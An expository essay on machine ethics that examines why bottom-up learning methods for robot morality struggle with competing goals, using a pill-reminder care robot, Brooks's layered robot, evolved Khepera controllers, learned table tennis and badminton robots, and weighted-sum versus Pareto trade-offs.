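# Bottom-up moral agents in robotics: why goal specification breaks down when objectives multiply or information conflicts

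## What bottom-up moral agents are and the claim about their limits

An artificial moral agent is a robot or computer program that takes moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. A bottom-up moral agent develops this ability through learning, evolution or trial and error, without an ethical theory to apply. A recurring judgement in machine ethics, the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers and robots, is that bottom-up methods work well when there is a single clear goal but badly when several goals compete or the information is confusing. Movement control has a single clear goal, since a robot either stays upright or falls over. If that judgement is right, it limits what a robot in a home or a hospital can learn about how to behave, since few situations there involve only one goal.

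Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, traces the phrase "artificial moral agent" to a 2000 paper by the philosophers Colin Allen and Gary Varner with Jason Zinser. Allen (2010) recalls in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that an artificial intelligence journal had invited him to write for it, and that he began by asking whether ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed at all. His main collaborators became Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre, and Iva Smit, a consultant with a background in psychology. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach write that artificial morality tries to design artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents. This modest aim leaves aside whether a machine could have free will or a mind, and the collaborators themselves disagreed about minds.

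Allen also distinguishes two levels of machine morality, operational and functional. In operational morality, the machine works in a closed setting with few options, so designers can foresee the situations and fix the acceptable responses in advance. Functional morality is needed when designers cannot foresee enough, so the machine has to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and choose among its options accordingly. The claim about bottom-up methods concerns functional morality, because operational tasks such as stopping a lift door from closing on a hand don't require a learning method.

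### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

In a top-down approach, designers start from an ethical theory or a set of rules and work out what a computer would need to apply it. They could start from the Ten Commandments, Kant's categorical imperative, Mill's utilitarianism or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Allen sees openness as the advantage, because the rules state the ethical commitments explicitly and people can use them to explain a decision afterwards. But it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply unambiguously in every situation, and some rules require more information than any machine could gather and process.

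Wallach, Franklin and Allen give the most exact definition of the bottom-up approach in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, a paper about LIDA, a software model of human cognition. They define a bottom-up design as one that uses prior theory, if at all, only to specify the task, and not to determine how the system works inside. So a designer who believes that suffering is bad may use that belief to decide which behaviour to reward, and the robot still counts as bottom-up as long as no part of its program uses the belief when the robot acts.

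Three families of method fall under the heading.

- Evolution: a computer generates many variants of a control program, scores each one, copies the best with small random changes and repeats the cycle.
- Learning: a single system changes its own behaviour in response to examples or feedback, in some proposals through stages like those that the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg described in children.
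- Behaviour-based robotics: engineers connect sensors to simple reactions and combine these into more complex conduct, without first giving the robot an internal model of its surroundings.

In another article from the same year, Wallach (2007) adds a more modest source, an engineer who adjusts a system until it works as intended. Wallach acknowledges that this blurs the distinction between bottom-up approaches and ordinary engineering. Builders of complex machines typically analyse the task from the top down and assemble the components from the bottom up.

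A hybrid approach combines learned behavior with explicit rules or principles. In Allen's version, a reactive layer learns sound responses to common situations, and a slower process then evaluates the results against principles. If an action turns out to have harmed someone, the system retrains its reactions or revises its principles. Allen thought hybrids were necessary because neither approach would be enough alone, but he said a machine able to correct itself in this way might be science fiction.

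### Reward, policy, goal and objective

Take a care robot whose job is to remind an elderly woman to take a pill at eight every evening. What the robot perceives (the time, whether the patient is in the room, whether the pillbox is open) is its state. A *policy* is the rule that maps that state to an action, such as speaking, waiting or calling a nurse. In mathematical notation, a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in state s. After the action the robot receives a *reward*, which is simply a number, and learning by reward means searching for the policy with the highest expected total:

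E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose the pillbox has a sensor, and the robot receives a reward of 1 if the box opens by half past eight and 0 otherwise. One quiet reminder gets the box open on 70 evenings in 100, and a reminder every two minutes gets it open on 95. Over thirty evenings, the quiet policy collects an average reward of 21 and the insistent one 28.5, so a robot that tries both for long enough will settle on insistence. Now suppose the patient can unplug the robot, and insistent reminders drive her to do so after two weeks. The insistent policy then collects only 13.3 for the month, and the quiet one does better, at least if γ is close to 1. The robot has become more considerate without any representation of consideration, only because annoying the patient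 now leads to fewer pillbox openings.

A *goal* is what people want the robot to achieve or respect, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the example, the goals are that the patient stays well, keeps a say in her own treatment and has some peace in the evening. An *objective* is the measurable quantity that stands for a goal during training, here the opening of a box. The objective does not always match the goals. The robot still earns 1 if the patient opens the box and throws the pill away, and it earns 0 if she leaves the box shut after her doctor has told her to skip a dose. *Goal specification* is the work of turning goals into objectives, examples or instructions from which a robot can learn.

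Evolutionary methods also need a score, called the *fitness function*, which usually applies to a whole trial. A designer might run a hundred versions of the reminder program through a simulated month, count the openings for each, and use the ten best to produce the next hundred. Behaviour-based robotics may have no formal score, but someone or something still has to tell better behaviour from worse. For example, the engineer watches the robot, dislikes what it does and changes a connection. Wallach allows for this case when he notes that the learning in a bottom-up design can be the engineer's own.

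### What the founding texts claim

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argue in *Why Machine Ethics?* that it is harder to say what makes a multipurpose robot good than a single-purpose machine. A good chess computer wins games, and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors with little supervision. Their designers' and users' purposes set the standard. For a multipurpose robot, it is unclear whether it should rush to help a stranger if that delays its owner's errands, and whether the owner should be able to choose that setting. It is also unclear whether the robot should hand control to a person whenever every option might harm somebody, since it might then not be autonomous enough to be useful. They conclude that engineers are very good at well-specified tasks but that "there's no clear task specification for moral behavior".

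Part of the trouble is that people disagree about morality, so there is no accepted code to copy. Another part is deciding what form a standard should take. An engineer may treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program, but these can be as specific as a speed limit or as abstract as a ban on harming people. They can also be hard, meaning the robot must never violate them, or soft, meaning it may stretch them to pursue something else. If the constraints are soft, the designer also needs a formula for settling conflicts between them.

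Wallach applies the point to learning and evolution. A top-down theory defines at the outset what is moral, whereas in bottom-up approaches, he writes, the goal, "if there is one, functions more as an ideal to be discovered". The designer creates an environment in which the agent explores and is rewarded for praiseworthy behaviour. For an agent that evolves, Wallach finds it unclear what the right goal would be and how anyone could usefully define it. In his other 2007 article, he asks how one would describe the survival of the "most moral", or of the just. Nobody knows what a fitness function for morality should measure. The magazine *Yale Scientific* later reported his similar view that bottom-up methods are good at combining different inputs but difficult to guide toward an explicitly ethical goal.

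The LIDA paper is the fullest source for the part of the claim about information. Wallach and colleagues write there that many ethical decisions require an agent to act when information is unclear, incomplete, confusing or even false, when nobody can predict the results with much certainty, and when values conflict. This describes ethical decisions in general and does not show that bottom-up agents cope worst with them. Elsewhere, the same writers tend towards the opposite view. Allen lists the ability to generalise to new situations from limited information as a strength of bottom-up methods. The drawback he names is that it is often unclear why a complex bottom-up system produced a particular outcome. Wallach discusses unclear contexts and inadequate information in connection with Asimov's laws, which are clearly top-down. The founding texts therefore support the worry about goals much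 better than the worry about information.

These judgements are also more tentative than the claim that grew out of them. Wallach says it is an open question whether complex moral faculties can develop from the bottom up, and that the answer will largely depend on future technology. Wallach and colleagues call the approach limited given the technology of their day and expect that breakthroughs in computer learning might help. The judgements did not rest on experiments in which a trained agent was given several goals and failed. Wallach noted in 2007 that hardly anyone had applied machine learning to moral development, so there was little to observe. A warning in Wallach and Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines*, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is closer to engineering experience. They caution that moral capacities evolved in a virtual environment may not work well in the physical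 world, but this problem also affects robots with only one goal.

Despite these difficulties, Stenseke argues in a thesis on morality and computation that designers should develop moral machines from the bottom up, and proposes a framework based on virtue ethics, which puts character and habit ahead of rules. Wallach had already noted a link between virtue ethics and bottom-up learning, since Aristotle thought that people become virtuous through experience.

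### The argument in five steps

None of the passages above sets out the whole argument from start to finish. The following version is a reconstruction from them.

1. A bottom-up method needs a signal that ranks behaviour as better or worse.
2. One measurable goal supplies such a signal.
3. Moral situations contain several goals, unclear goals or unclear facts.
4. In those situations the signal no longer settles what the robot should do.
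5. So bottom-up methods fail to produce acceptable moral conduct.

Step 1 is hard to dispute if "signal" covers an engineer's disapproval as well as a number. The signal need not come from an ethical theory. Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed one alternative, the Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, and tries to pick out the machine. The machine fails if the judge does better than chance. A designer could in principle train a robot on the results. But they recognized that resembling a human being may be too low a standard. This is a bigger problem for training, because the robot would be rewarded as much for copying ordinary human faults as for behaving well.

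In step 2, "measurable" matters more than "one". A care robot whose only goal is to protect the patient's dignity still has no signal to guide it, because no sensor measures dignity. The chess program is better off because the rules of chess define winning.

Step 3 combines three problems that have different causes. The problem of *several goals* can arise even when all the information is clear. Suppose that at twenty past eight the patient says she does not want the pill tonight. The robot has understood her, the dose is due, and the designers have measures for both things they care about, doses taken and refusals respected. The robot lacks a ranking or a trade-off between the two, and it could not get one by observing more about the evening. A researcher can test for this problem by giving a learner two or more objectives with full information and checking whether the objectives alone determine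 an action or someone has to add a further judgement.

With *unclear goals*, the robot may have only one goal, but its training does not determine which. Suppose a robot learns from recordings of a nurse at work, and on every recorded evening the dose was due and the patient had also asked for a reminder. "Remind her when the dose is due" and "remind her when she wants it" both fit the recordings exactly, but they lead to different actions if she later withdraws the request. More recordings of the same kind would not help, but a recording of even one evening when the nurse had to choose between the two would. The matching experiment is to train a system on situations where two goals agree and then observe it where they diverge.

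*Unclear facts* can make a robot fail even when its goal is settled. Suppose its only goal is that a patient never takes a double dose. The pillbox sensor has failed, and the patient says she has not had her pill, but her memory is poor. The robot doesn't know whether she has taken it, though it might find out by counting the remaining pills or calling the nurse. Missing information, such as a sensor that gives no reading, is easier for a robot to notice than false information, such as a wrong reading. Researchers can test how a learner handles unclear facts by holding the goal fixed, degrading the information and observing what it does. On Allen's view, bottom-up methods might do rather well on this test.

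Real cases combine the three problems. When a patient with dementia refuses her medicine, protecting her health conflicts with respecting her autonomy, the standard for how much a refusal counts is unclear, and it is uncertain whether she understood the question. If a robot behaves badly there, the failure alone does not show which problem caused it.

Another objection concerns the scope of step 3. The reviewer of *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that Wallach and Allen modelled robot morality on general-purpose human ethics, when a morality for special-purpose robots might be more tractable. Designers can sometimes remove the moral problem. A lift is in effect a driverless train, but it never has to choose whom to run over because its enclosed vertical track keeps people out of the way. A robot can also stop and pass a hard case to a person. This reply works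 for lifts and factory arms, but much less well for a household assistant, which must move among people and do many kinds of job to be useful, and would be a nuisance if it called for help at every small conflict.

A robot with the pillbox reward keeps reminding the patient after she refuses, because the box is still shut. Step 4 therefore isn't a prediction that the robot will hesitate. The reward determines what the robot will do without determining what it *should* do, and to an observer the robot looks confident. This omission becomes visible only when the designers have refused to commit to a single number.

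The move from 4 to 5 is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that a bottom-up method cannot obtain what is missing, whether that is a trade-off between goals, an example that separates two readings or a fact about the patient. A learner that can ask its user a question may be able to obtain some of these. The move also needs a comparison with rule-following robots. A robot given the two rules "protect the patient's health" and "respect her refusals" would also be stuck at twenty past eight. Allen grants that abstract principles sometimes conflict, and that without some higher principle to decide between them, duties, consequences and dispositions all matter and none is paramount. If so, any agent that has to act on competing goals may face this difficulty, largely regardless of how its builders produced its conduct.

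## Why learning works when one result can be measured

To explain why bottom-up methods succeed, steps 1 and 2 of the argument claim that these methods need a signal and that one measurable goal supplies it. Movement control is a natural place to check both claims, because engineers have built wandering, driving and ball-playing robots from the bottom up since the 1980s. Their results support step 1, if an engineer's judgement counts as a signal. Step 2 needs correcting, because the "single objective" in the projects described below was often a mixture of several, which engineers adjusted until the robot behaved as they wanted.

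### Brooks's layered robot

In the mid-1980s, designers typically built a mobile robot's controller as a chain of programs. One read the sensors, the next turned the readings into a map, and others planned a route, carried out the plan and drove the motors. Every program had to work before the robot could move. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks instead split the controller by behaviour. The lowest layer is a complete controller on its own, and each further layer adds a more specific kind of behaviour. Brooks named the design a *subsumption architecture* because higher layers can take over, or subsume, the roles of lower ones. Wallach counts it among the bottom-up approaches.

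Each layer consists of modules, small programs that run at their own pace and send each other messages along fixed connections, or "wires". The modules have no central controller or shared memory. Brooks planned eight levels of competence and had built the first two and part of the third when he published.

- Layer 0 avoids contact. A sonar module turns echoes from twelve sensors into a rough map of nearby obstacles. If something is dead ahead, another module sends a halt signal. A further module treats every obstacle as a force that pushes the robot away, more strongly the closer it is, and adds the forces together. When the total is large enough, a module named Runaway orders the robot to turn and move off.
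- Layer 1 wanders. One module picks a new heading every ten seconds or so. Another, named Avoid, combines this heading with the total force from layer 0, so the robot goes roughly the chosen way but steers around obstacles.
- Layer 2 explores. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module stops the wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. A path planner then sends headings to Avoid until the robot is close to the end of the corridor.

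A higher layer overrides a lower one through the wiring. In *suppression*, a wire from the higher layer ends at a lower module's input, and any message on it replaces the module's usual input for a fixed time. For example, Avoid's command replaces Runaway's on the way to the motors. In *inhibition*, the wire ends at a module's output and blocks its messages for a fixed time. The lower layer keeps running and has no information about the layer above it. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the lower layer's commands get through again, so a fault higher up leaves the robot less capable but still able to avoid obstacles.

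The physical robot was about 17 inches across. It wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, although Brooks adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow. With only layer 0 running, two people could herd it through doorways. With layer 2 running, it sometimes chose a destination on the far side of a wall because of a sonar error. The pull toward the destination and the push away from the wall then nearly cancelled out, and the robot stopped. After a few seconds, the idle timer started a search for another corridor, which got it moving again.

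Brooks improved this robot using his own judgement rather than a score, and the robot itself learned nothing. He debugged layer 0 thoroughly before adding layer 1, and then left layer 0 unchanged. When he noticed the robot overshooting as it wandered, he suggested that it might one day adjust the relevant settings itself. This example therefore supports step 1 only in the broad sense, where the engineer does the learning.

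Brooks treated movement as a task with several goals, and he listed "multiple goals" first among his requirements for a mobile robot. His example is a robot that inspects railway tracks. When it hears a train, getting off the tracks becomes far more important than checking the last few ties, but it must still keep its balance. His design copes with such conflicts because he decided in advance which message takes priority. The general problem of choosing between competing behaviours arises when no designer can do that.

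### Evolving a robot that drives without crashing

Wallach's example of a basic task that engineers can specify is a robot that navigates a room without bumping into walls or obstacles. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada set out to evolve that ability on a real robot instead of programming it. The robot, named Khepera, was a disc 55 millimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, placed it in a looping corridor only 8 to 12 centimetres wide and scored each controller by this fitness function:

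Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed in either direction). Δv is the difference between the wheels' speeds, taking direction into account, from 0 when both turn equally fast the same way to 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions. The variable i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which rises towards 1 as the robot nears a wall. Floreano and Mondada chose these variables partly because the robot could measure all three by itself.

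The worked values show what each factor contributes. In most rows, i is 0.2 because the corridor was so narrow that at least one sensor was slightly active most of the time.

| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Score | Score with one factor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight at 60% of full speed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.48 | |
| Spins on the spot at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 without (1 − √Δv) |
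| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 without V |
| Pushes against a wall, wheels turning at full speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 without (1 − i) |

Without the straightness factor, the spinning robot would beat the good driver by 0.8 to 0.48. Without the speed factor, a motionless robot would tie with the good driver, and would win whenever the good driver moved closer to a wall. Without the obstacle factor, the robot pushing against the wall would get a perfect score and the good driver only 0.6. Each factor therefore lowers the score of a bad behavior that the other two would reward. Because the factors are multiplied, a zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero.

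The square root makes the straightness factor sensitive to small values of Δv. A Δv of only 0.02 lowers the good driver's score from 0.48 to 0.41. A robot that spins at half speed still scores about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the good driver's score, so the factor discourages spinning without ruling it out.

The controller was a small neural network that linked the eight sensors to the two motors, with feedback between the motor units so that recent movements could influence the next one. Evolution adjusted the strengths of these links. Each generation contained 80 controllers, which took turns in the same physical robot. Each controller drove for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The wheels then turned at random speeds for 5 seconds so that the next controller wouldn't start in a good or bad position left by the previous one. A generation therefore took just under 39 minutes,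 which matches the reported figure, and all 100 generations took about 65 hours. After each generation, the program copied controllers in proportion to their scores, sometimes mixed two of them, and made small random changes.

In the first generations most controllers spun in place, and the best moved straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second. By about the fiftieth generation the best were close to optimal, driving smooth laps of the corridor and never hitting a wall. Several runs gave the same result. The best controllers also avoided unfamiliar objects under different lighting and worked in other Khepera robots.

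The robots also developed habits that nobody had specified. Khepera could reach 80 millimetres per second, but the best controllers never went above 48, even when evolution continued to the 200th generation. Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the sensors, which updated only every 300 milliseconds. At top speed the robot would have covered 24 millimetres between readings, in a corridor that left it only 25 to 65 millimetres to spare. The robot was perfectly round, but evolution favoured controllers that drove with the six-sensor side in front. Those that drove the other way, with only two sensors in front, got stuck in corners and soon died out.

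So Khepera's single score combined several objectives. Floreano and Mondada observe that no factor could reach its maximum without lowering one of the others, and that evolution had to find a balance among speed, straightness and distance from walls. The formula they had designed set the terms of that balance. Their follow-up paper, *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, describes the function as "very precisely engineered". It adds that designing such a function takes effort and practical trials even for a simple task, since nobody can specify in advance exactly what an autonomous robot should do.

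The follow-up experiment tested how much of this engineering was necessary. It dropped the straightness factor, leaving V(1 − i), and gave the robot a simulated battery that ran out after 50 actions. A black patch on the floor, under a small tower of lights, recharged the battery. The robot scored nothing while on the patch, and a trial lasted at most 150 actions. After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best controller drove the robot along nearly straight paths across the arena and returned it to the patch when about a tenth of its charge was left, although the formula had no term for the patch or the battery.

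Floreano and Mondada knew that this formula would reward a robot for spinning far from the walls, but the battery made that a poor choice. A robot that spun without recharging could collect points for only 50 of the 150 actions, which limited its score to about 0.33, while they estimated that the best achievable score was 0.7. They had moved part of the specification from the formula to the robot's surroundings. This worked less well with obstacles. When they added obstacles from the start, the robot did not learn to reach the patch reliably. When they added them only after it had learned to recharge, almost 1,000 hours of evolution produced controllers that reached the patch from only a few starting positions.

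### Learned movement in 2025 and 2026

Learned controllers have since become far more capable. Ace, a table tennis robot arm from Sony's AI research division, uses nine synchronised cameras and three other vision systems to track the ball and its spin. It learned its control by reinforcement learning, or learning by reward, without first building a model to predict the effects of its actions. *Nature* published the research in April 2026. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* reports that a year earlier Ace had played five elite players, each with more than ten years' experience, and two professionals. It won three of the five elite matches, lost both professional ones and returned 75% of serves. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that it won seven of 13 individual games against the elite players and one of seven against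 the professionals.

Seven opponents are a small sample, but later matches support the same conclusion. In December 2025 Ace beat three of four new opponents and lost only to a professional. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports wins against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, whom it lists as number 26 in the world. The company reported these later wins itself, though it says the matches followed official competition rules.

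Table tennis comes close to the ideal case for step 2, because its rules define a point and a win. The matches in the *Nature* study followed such rules and had licensed umpires. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, suggests in Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) that similar techniques could be used in manufacturing and in service robots. That is plausible for the fast perception and control, but a service robot in a home would have no umpire to decide whether it had done well.

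A badminton robot from ETH Zurich shows more clearly what engineers put into a reward. In *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators*, Ma, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) mounted an arm and a racket on a four-legged robot and trained one policy in simulation to control all 18 of its motors. The policy then ran on the physical robot, which spotted the shuttlecock with its own camera. The robot missed some shots in games with amateur players, but its best rally lasted ten shots. On average, it took 0.357 seconds after the opponent's hit to calculate where to meet the shuttlecock, leaving 0.654 seconds to get there.

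"Play badminton well" is a single goal in ordinary language. The training turned it into several weighted terms, some of which reward the robot and some of which penalise it:

- racket position: how close the racket is to the target point at the moment of the swing
- racket orientation: how closely the racket face matches the required angle
- racket velocity: how closely the swing matches the required speed
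- perception error: how far the robot's estimate of the shuttlecock's position is from the true position
- joint torque: how hard the motors work
- joint acceleration: how abruptly the joints change speed

The terms for the swing apply only at the instant when the racket should meet the shuttlecock, so the robot can find its own way to reach that point. Training also includes hardware limits, such as the current the arm may draw, as constraints. Separate rules, which the engineers can configure, fix the height, speed and angle of each swing, so the policy doesn't choose its shots.

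Changing the weights changes how the robot plays. When Ma and colleagues first applied the torque and acceleration penalties equally to all joints, the robot reached nearby shuttlecocks mainly by tilting its body and stretching its arm. Lower penalties on the legs produced livelier footwork. Neither style is wrong, so the engineers could choose the one they preferred.

The perception term was harder to choose. The robot's camera moves with its body, so the robot has to keep the shuttlecock in view while it prepares to swing. Ma and colleagues penalised only errors in the shuttlecock's estimated position. In one recorded shot, their robot leaned back to watch the shuttlecock for an extra tenth of a second, then leaned forward to hit it. For comparison, they trained another policy with a reward for keeping the shuttlecock in view. It estimated the position about as well but used more mechanical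 power per swing, because it kept the shuttlecock in view even when this made its movements inefficient. They warn that a larger weight on this reward would have overemphasised tracking at the expense of other important behaviour. Basing the term on the result engineers care about is safer than basing it on a means to that result, which can teach a robot the wrong goal.

The badminton robot also bears on Wallach and Allen's warning about the gap between virtual and physical environments. Ma and colleagues narrowed that gap for movement by recording how the real camera's errors grew with distance and rotation, then building these errors into the simulation. They also varied the friction and the robot's mass, and occasionally pushed the simulated robot. Some of the gap remains, since they expect the errors to change with the lighting. But they could measure the physical quantities that the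 simulation got wrong. It is much less clear what a designer would measure to check whether simulated patients respond to a refused reminder as real ones do.

### Three conditions for a composite objective

The Khepera robot's score combined three aims, and the badminton robot's reward combined at least six. Both robots still learned, so having several objectives is not enough by itself to make a bottom-up method fail. Engineers were able to combine the objectives into one number because three conditions held.

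1. They agreed on what good behaviour looks like.
2. They could observe whether the robot was behaving that way.
3. They could retune the terms and weights until it did.

In these projects, it was easy to assume that people agreed on what counted as a good result. No one who builds a driving robot wants it to hit the wall, and badminton players want the racket to meet the shuttlecock. Where tastes could differ, such as over lively legs or a stretched arm, any of the results was acceptable. The engineers only had to recognise a good result, not agree on the weights. Agreeing on the weights would have been difficult, because few people have an opinion on how much torque a millimetre of accuracy is worth.

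The second condition is that the sensors must supply the numbers for the objective, and people must be able to see when those numbers are misleading. A spinning Khepera could earn a high score on a badly designed formula, but anyone watching would have known within seconds that something was wrong. An objective can be quite crude if its failures are this visible. If nobody can tell a good result from one that merely scores well, the engineers have no reason to change the formula.

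Retuning also depends on being able to fail many times without doing much damage or losing much time. Khepera ran for weeks and spent most of that time crashing into things, which did no harm because it was sturdy and weighed 70 grams. The badminton policy approached its maximum reward after less than five hours of simulated practice on a single graphics processor, so the team could try another set of weights within days. Sony AI had months between tournaments to improve Ace.

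The pill-reminder robot shows how a moral task could fall short on each condition. The patient, her daughter and her doctor may disagree about how often the robot should repeat a reminder after she has refused. A visitor watching for an evening might not notice that the patient had begun to feel managed in her own home, and the pillbox sensor could not detect it. The designers also cannot put a frail person through thousands of bad evenings while they look for the right weights. A better simulator might ease this last problem, and closer observation might ease the second. Neither would settle the disagreement, because every new set of weights would please one of the three people at another's expense, and the designers would have no agreed result to tune towards.

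## Why several goals leave the right action undetermined

The engineers who tuned the driving and badminton robots could recognise a good result. Step 4 of the argument is that when several goals compete, no signal determines what the robot should do. The clearest test of that claim is a case where the facts are known and each goal can be measured well, but no single action is best for every goal.

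### Choosing between behaviours

Builders of behaviour-based robots faced a practical version of this problem in the 1980s. A robot made of many simple behaviours has only one set of wheels, so at every moment its controller must choose which behaviour drives them. Roboticists call this the *action-selection problem*. Brooks handled it by giving the layers of his robot a fixed order of priority.

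A fixed order of priority fails when the importance of a behaviour changes with the situation. Suppose a care robot has one behaviour that recharges its battery once it falls below 30% and another that reminds a patient to take her pill. If recharging always comes first, the robot may leave for its charger at eight o'clock, just when the pill is due, even though its 29% charge would last two more hours, and the patient misses her dose. If the reminder always comes first and the patient refuses the pill, the robot keeps reminding her until its battery dies, and she gets no reminder the next evening. The right order depends on how low the battery is and how much the dose matters that night. A designer can add special rules for such cases, but ten behaviours make 45 pairs, and any pair may need its own rules.

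In the late 1980s Pattie Maes, then at MIT, replaced the fixed order with levels of activation that rise and fall. A behaviour gains activation when it suits the current situation and when it would serve one of the robot's goals. It passes some activation to behaviours that help make it possible and takes some from behaviours that would undo its work. The robot then carries out a behaviour that is currently possible and whose activation has passed a threshold. The designer no longer ranks the behaviours, but still sets the numbers that determine how much goals count relative to the current situation.

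In the 1990s, Julio Rosenblatt at Carnegie Mellon University developed an architecture for robot vehicles in which every behaviour votes for or against every possible steering command. An arbiter multiplies each vote by the weight of the behaviour that cast it, adds the results for each command and picks the command with the highest total. The following invented votes are for a vehicle with a tree straight ahead.

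| Command | Avoid obstacles | Follow the route | Total, equal weights | Total, obstacle weight cut to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +1 | +0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Straight on | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right | +1 | +0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The vehicle turns left if the weights are equal, but hits the tree if the obstacle weight is lower. Voting on whole commands avoids a problem with averaging, which would combine "swerve left" and "swerve right" into "straight on". Voting also lets the weights change during a mission, but Rosenblatt's design needed a separate module to change them, which someone had to write.

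Animals also change their priorities with the situation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. They grant that a region at the front of the brain may represent different rewards on something like a common scale, but food has a higher value on that scale when an animal is hungry, and drink when it is thirsty. They take this as evidence against a single reward. It does count against fixed weights, but it is weaker evidence against a single reward than they suggest, because a designer can make that reward depend on an animal's hunger or a robot's battery level.

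In some recent systems, a person changes the priorities. The driving system in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) has separate rewards for fast driving, comfortable driving and an emergency stop, and uses the one that matches the passenger's request. This works because the car has only one passenger to obey and there are few possible requests. A care robot that takes requests from a patient, the patient's daughter and a doctor would first have to decide whose request to follow.

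### A compromise that no weights select

Activation levels and votes both combine several concerns into one number per action. To see what this combining does, it helps to keep the concerns apart first. A *vector reward* is a list of numbers, one for each objective. A *scalarisation* turns the list into a single number, usually by a weighted sum. If the care robot's two objectives are health and autonomy, and w is a weight between 0 and 1, the weighted sum is:

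S = w × health + (1 − w) × autonomy

Suppose the designers are choosing among three policies for evenings when the patient refuses her pill, and the scores show how well each policy serves the two objectives.

| Policy | What the robot does after a refusal | Health | Autonomy | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repeats the reminder until she takes the pill | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | Explains once what the pill is for, then accepts her answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
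| C | Drops the subject at once | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Policies A, B and C are all on it, since switching from any one to another lowers the score on at least one objective. A policy D with scores of 3 and 4 would not be on the front, because B would dominate it by giving the same autonomy and more health. The objectives alone are enough to rule out D, but not to choose among A, B and C.

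A weighted sum does select an action, but never B. B scores 4 whatever the weight, while A scores at least 5 when w is 0.5 or more and C scores at least 5 when w is 0.5 or less. On a graph of health against autonomy, the straight line from A to C passes through (5, 5). B lies between that line and the origin, in a concave part of the Pareto front, and Vamplew and colleagues note that no weighted sum favours a policy in such a region. If B scored 6 on both goals, it would lie beyond the line, and any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

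A designer who trains the robot under every weight from 0 to 1 will see it either insist or give in at once, and may wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

Other formulas can select B. If a policy's score is the lower of its two numbers, A and C get 0 and B gets 4. If the score is the product of the two, as the Khepera robot's score was a product of its terms, B gets 16 and the others get 0. The difficulty with B therefore comes from using weighted sums, not from using a single number. But the designer can't determine from the six scores whether to multiply them or take the lower one. Choosing a formula means taking a view on how badly a patient may do on one value for the sake of the other.

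Some priorities are harder to turn into a number. A *lexicographic* ordering puts one objective strictly first and uses the next only to break ties, for example "protect health, and respect her wishes only when doing so makes no difference to health". Vamplew and colleagues observe that no single number can represent such an ordering, which is true when the scores can vary continuously. For a short list of fixed outcomes, a large enough weight on health gives the same ranking.

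Researchers in machine ethics already use vector rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists 13 papers that train agents on several objectives. Such training can identify the efficient trade-offs, but *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) points out that it doesn't determine which of them to deploy. Ecoffet and Lehman try to settle that choice through a vote among ethical theories.

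### Taking turns

The robot could also alternate, insisting on Monday, giving in on Tuesday, and so on. Over a month, health and autonomy would then average 5 each, which beats B on both, but every evening one of the two would score 0.

Scoring by the lower number shows how much depends on when the averaging happens.

| Conduct over the month | Average health and autonomy | Lower of the two averages | Average of each evening's lower score |
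|---|---|---|---|
| B every evening | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and C on alternate evenings | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 |

A designer who averages the values over the month before scoring them will prefer alternation, while one who scores each evening before averaging will prefer B. Both use the same rule and the same facts, but they disagree about whether fairness between the two values should be judged over the month or each evening.

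An average of 5 over the month is only meaningful if a good evening can make up for a bad one. In some conflicts it clearly can. Two residents who want different television channels can take turns, and neither has a complaint if each gets half the evenings. But on most views of autonomy, if the robot wears down a patient's refusal on Monday, its silence on Tuesday doesn't undo that. The health score may not add up across evenings either, since some medicines do little good if the patient takes only every second dose.

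Averaging over people raises the same question more sharply. A robot that always insists with one patient and always gives in to her neighbour also averages 5 and 5. The first patient would be right to think that her neighbour's freedom does not make up for her own lack of it.

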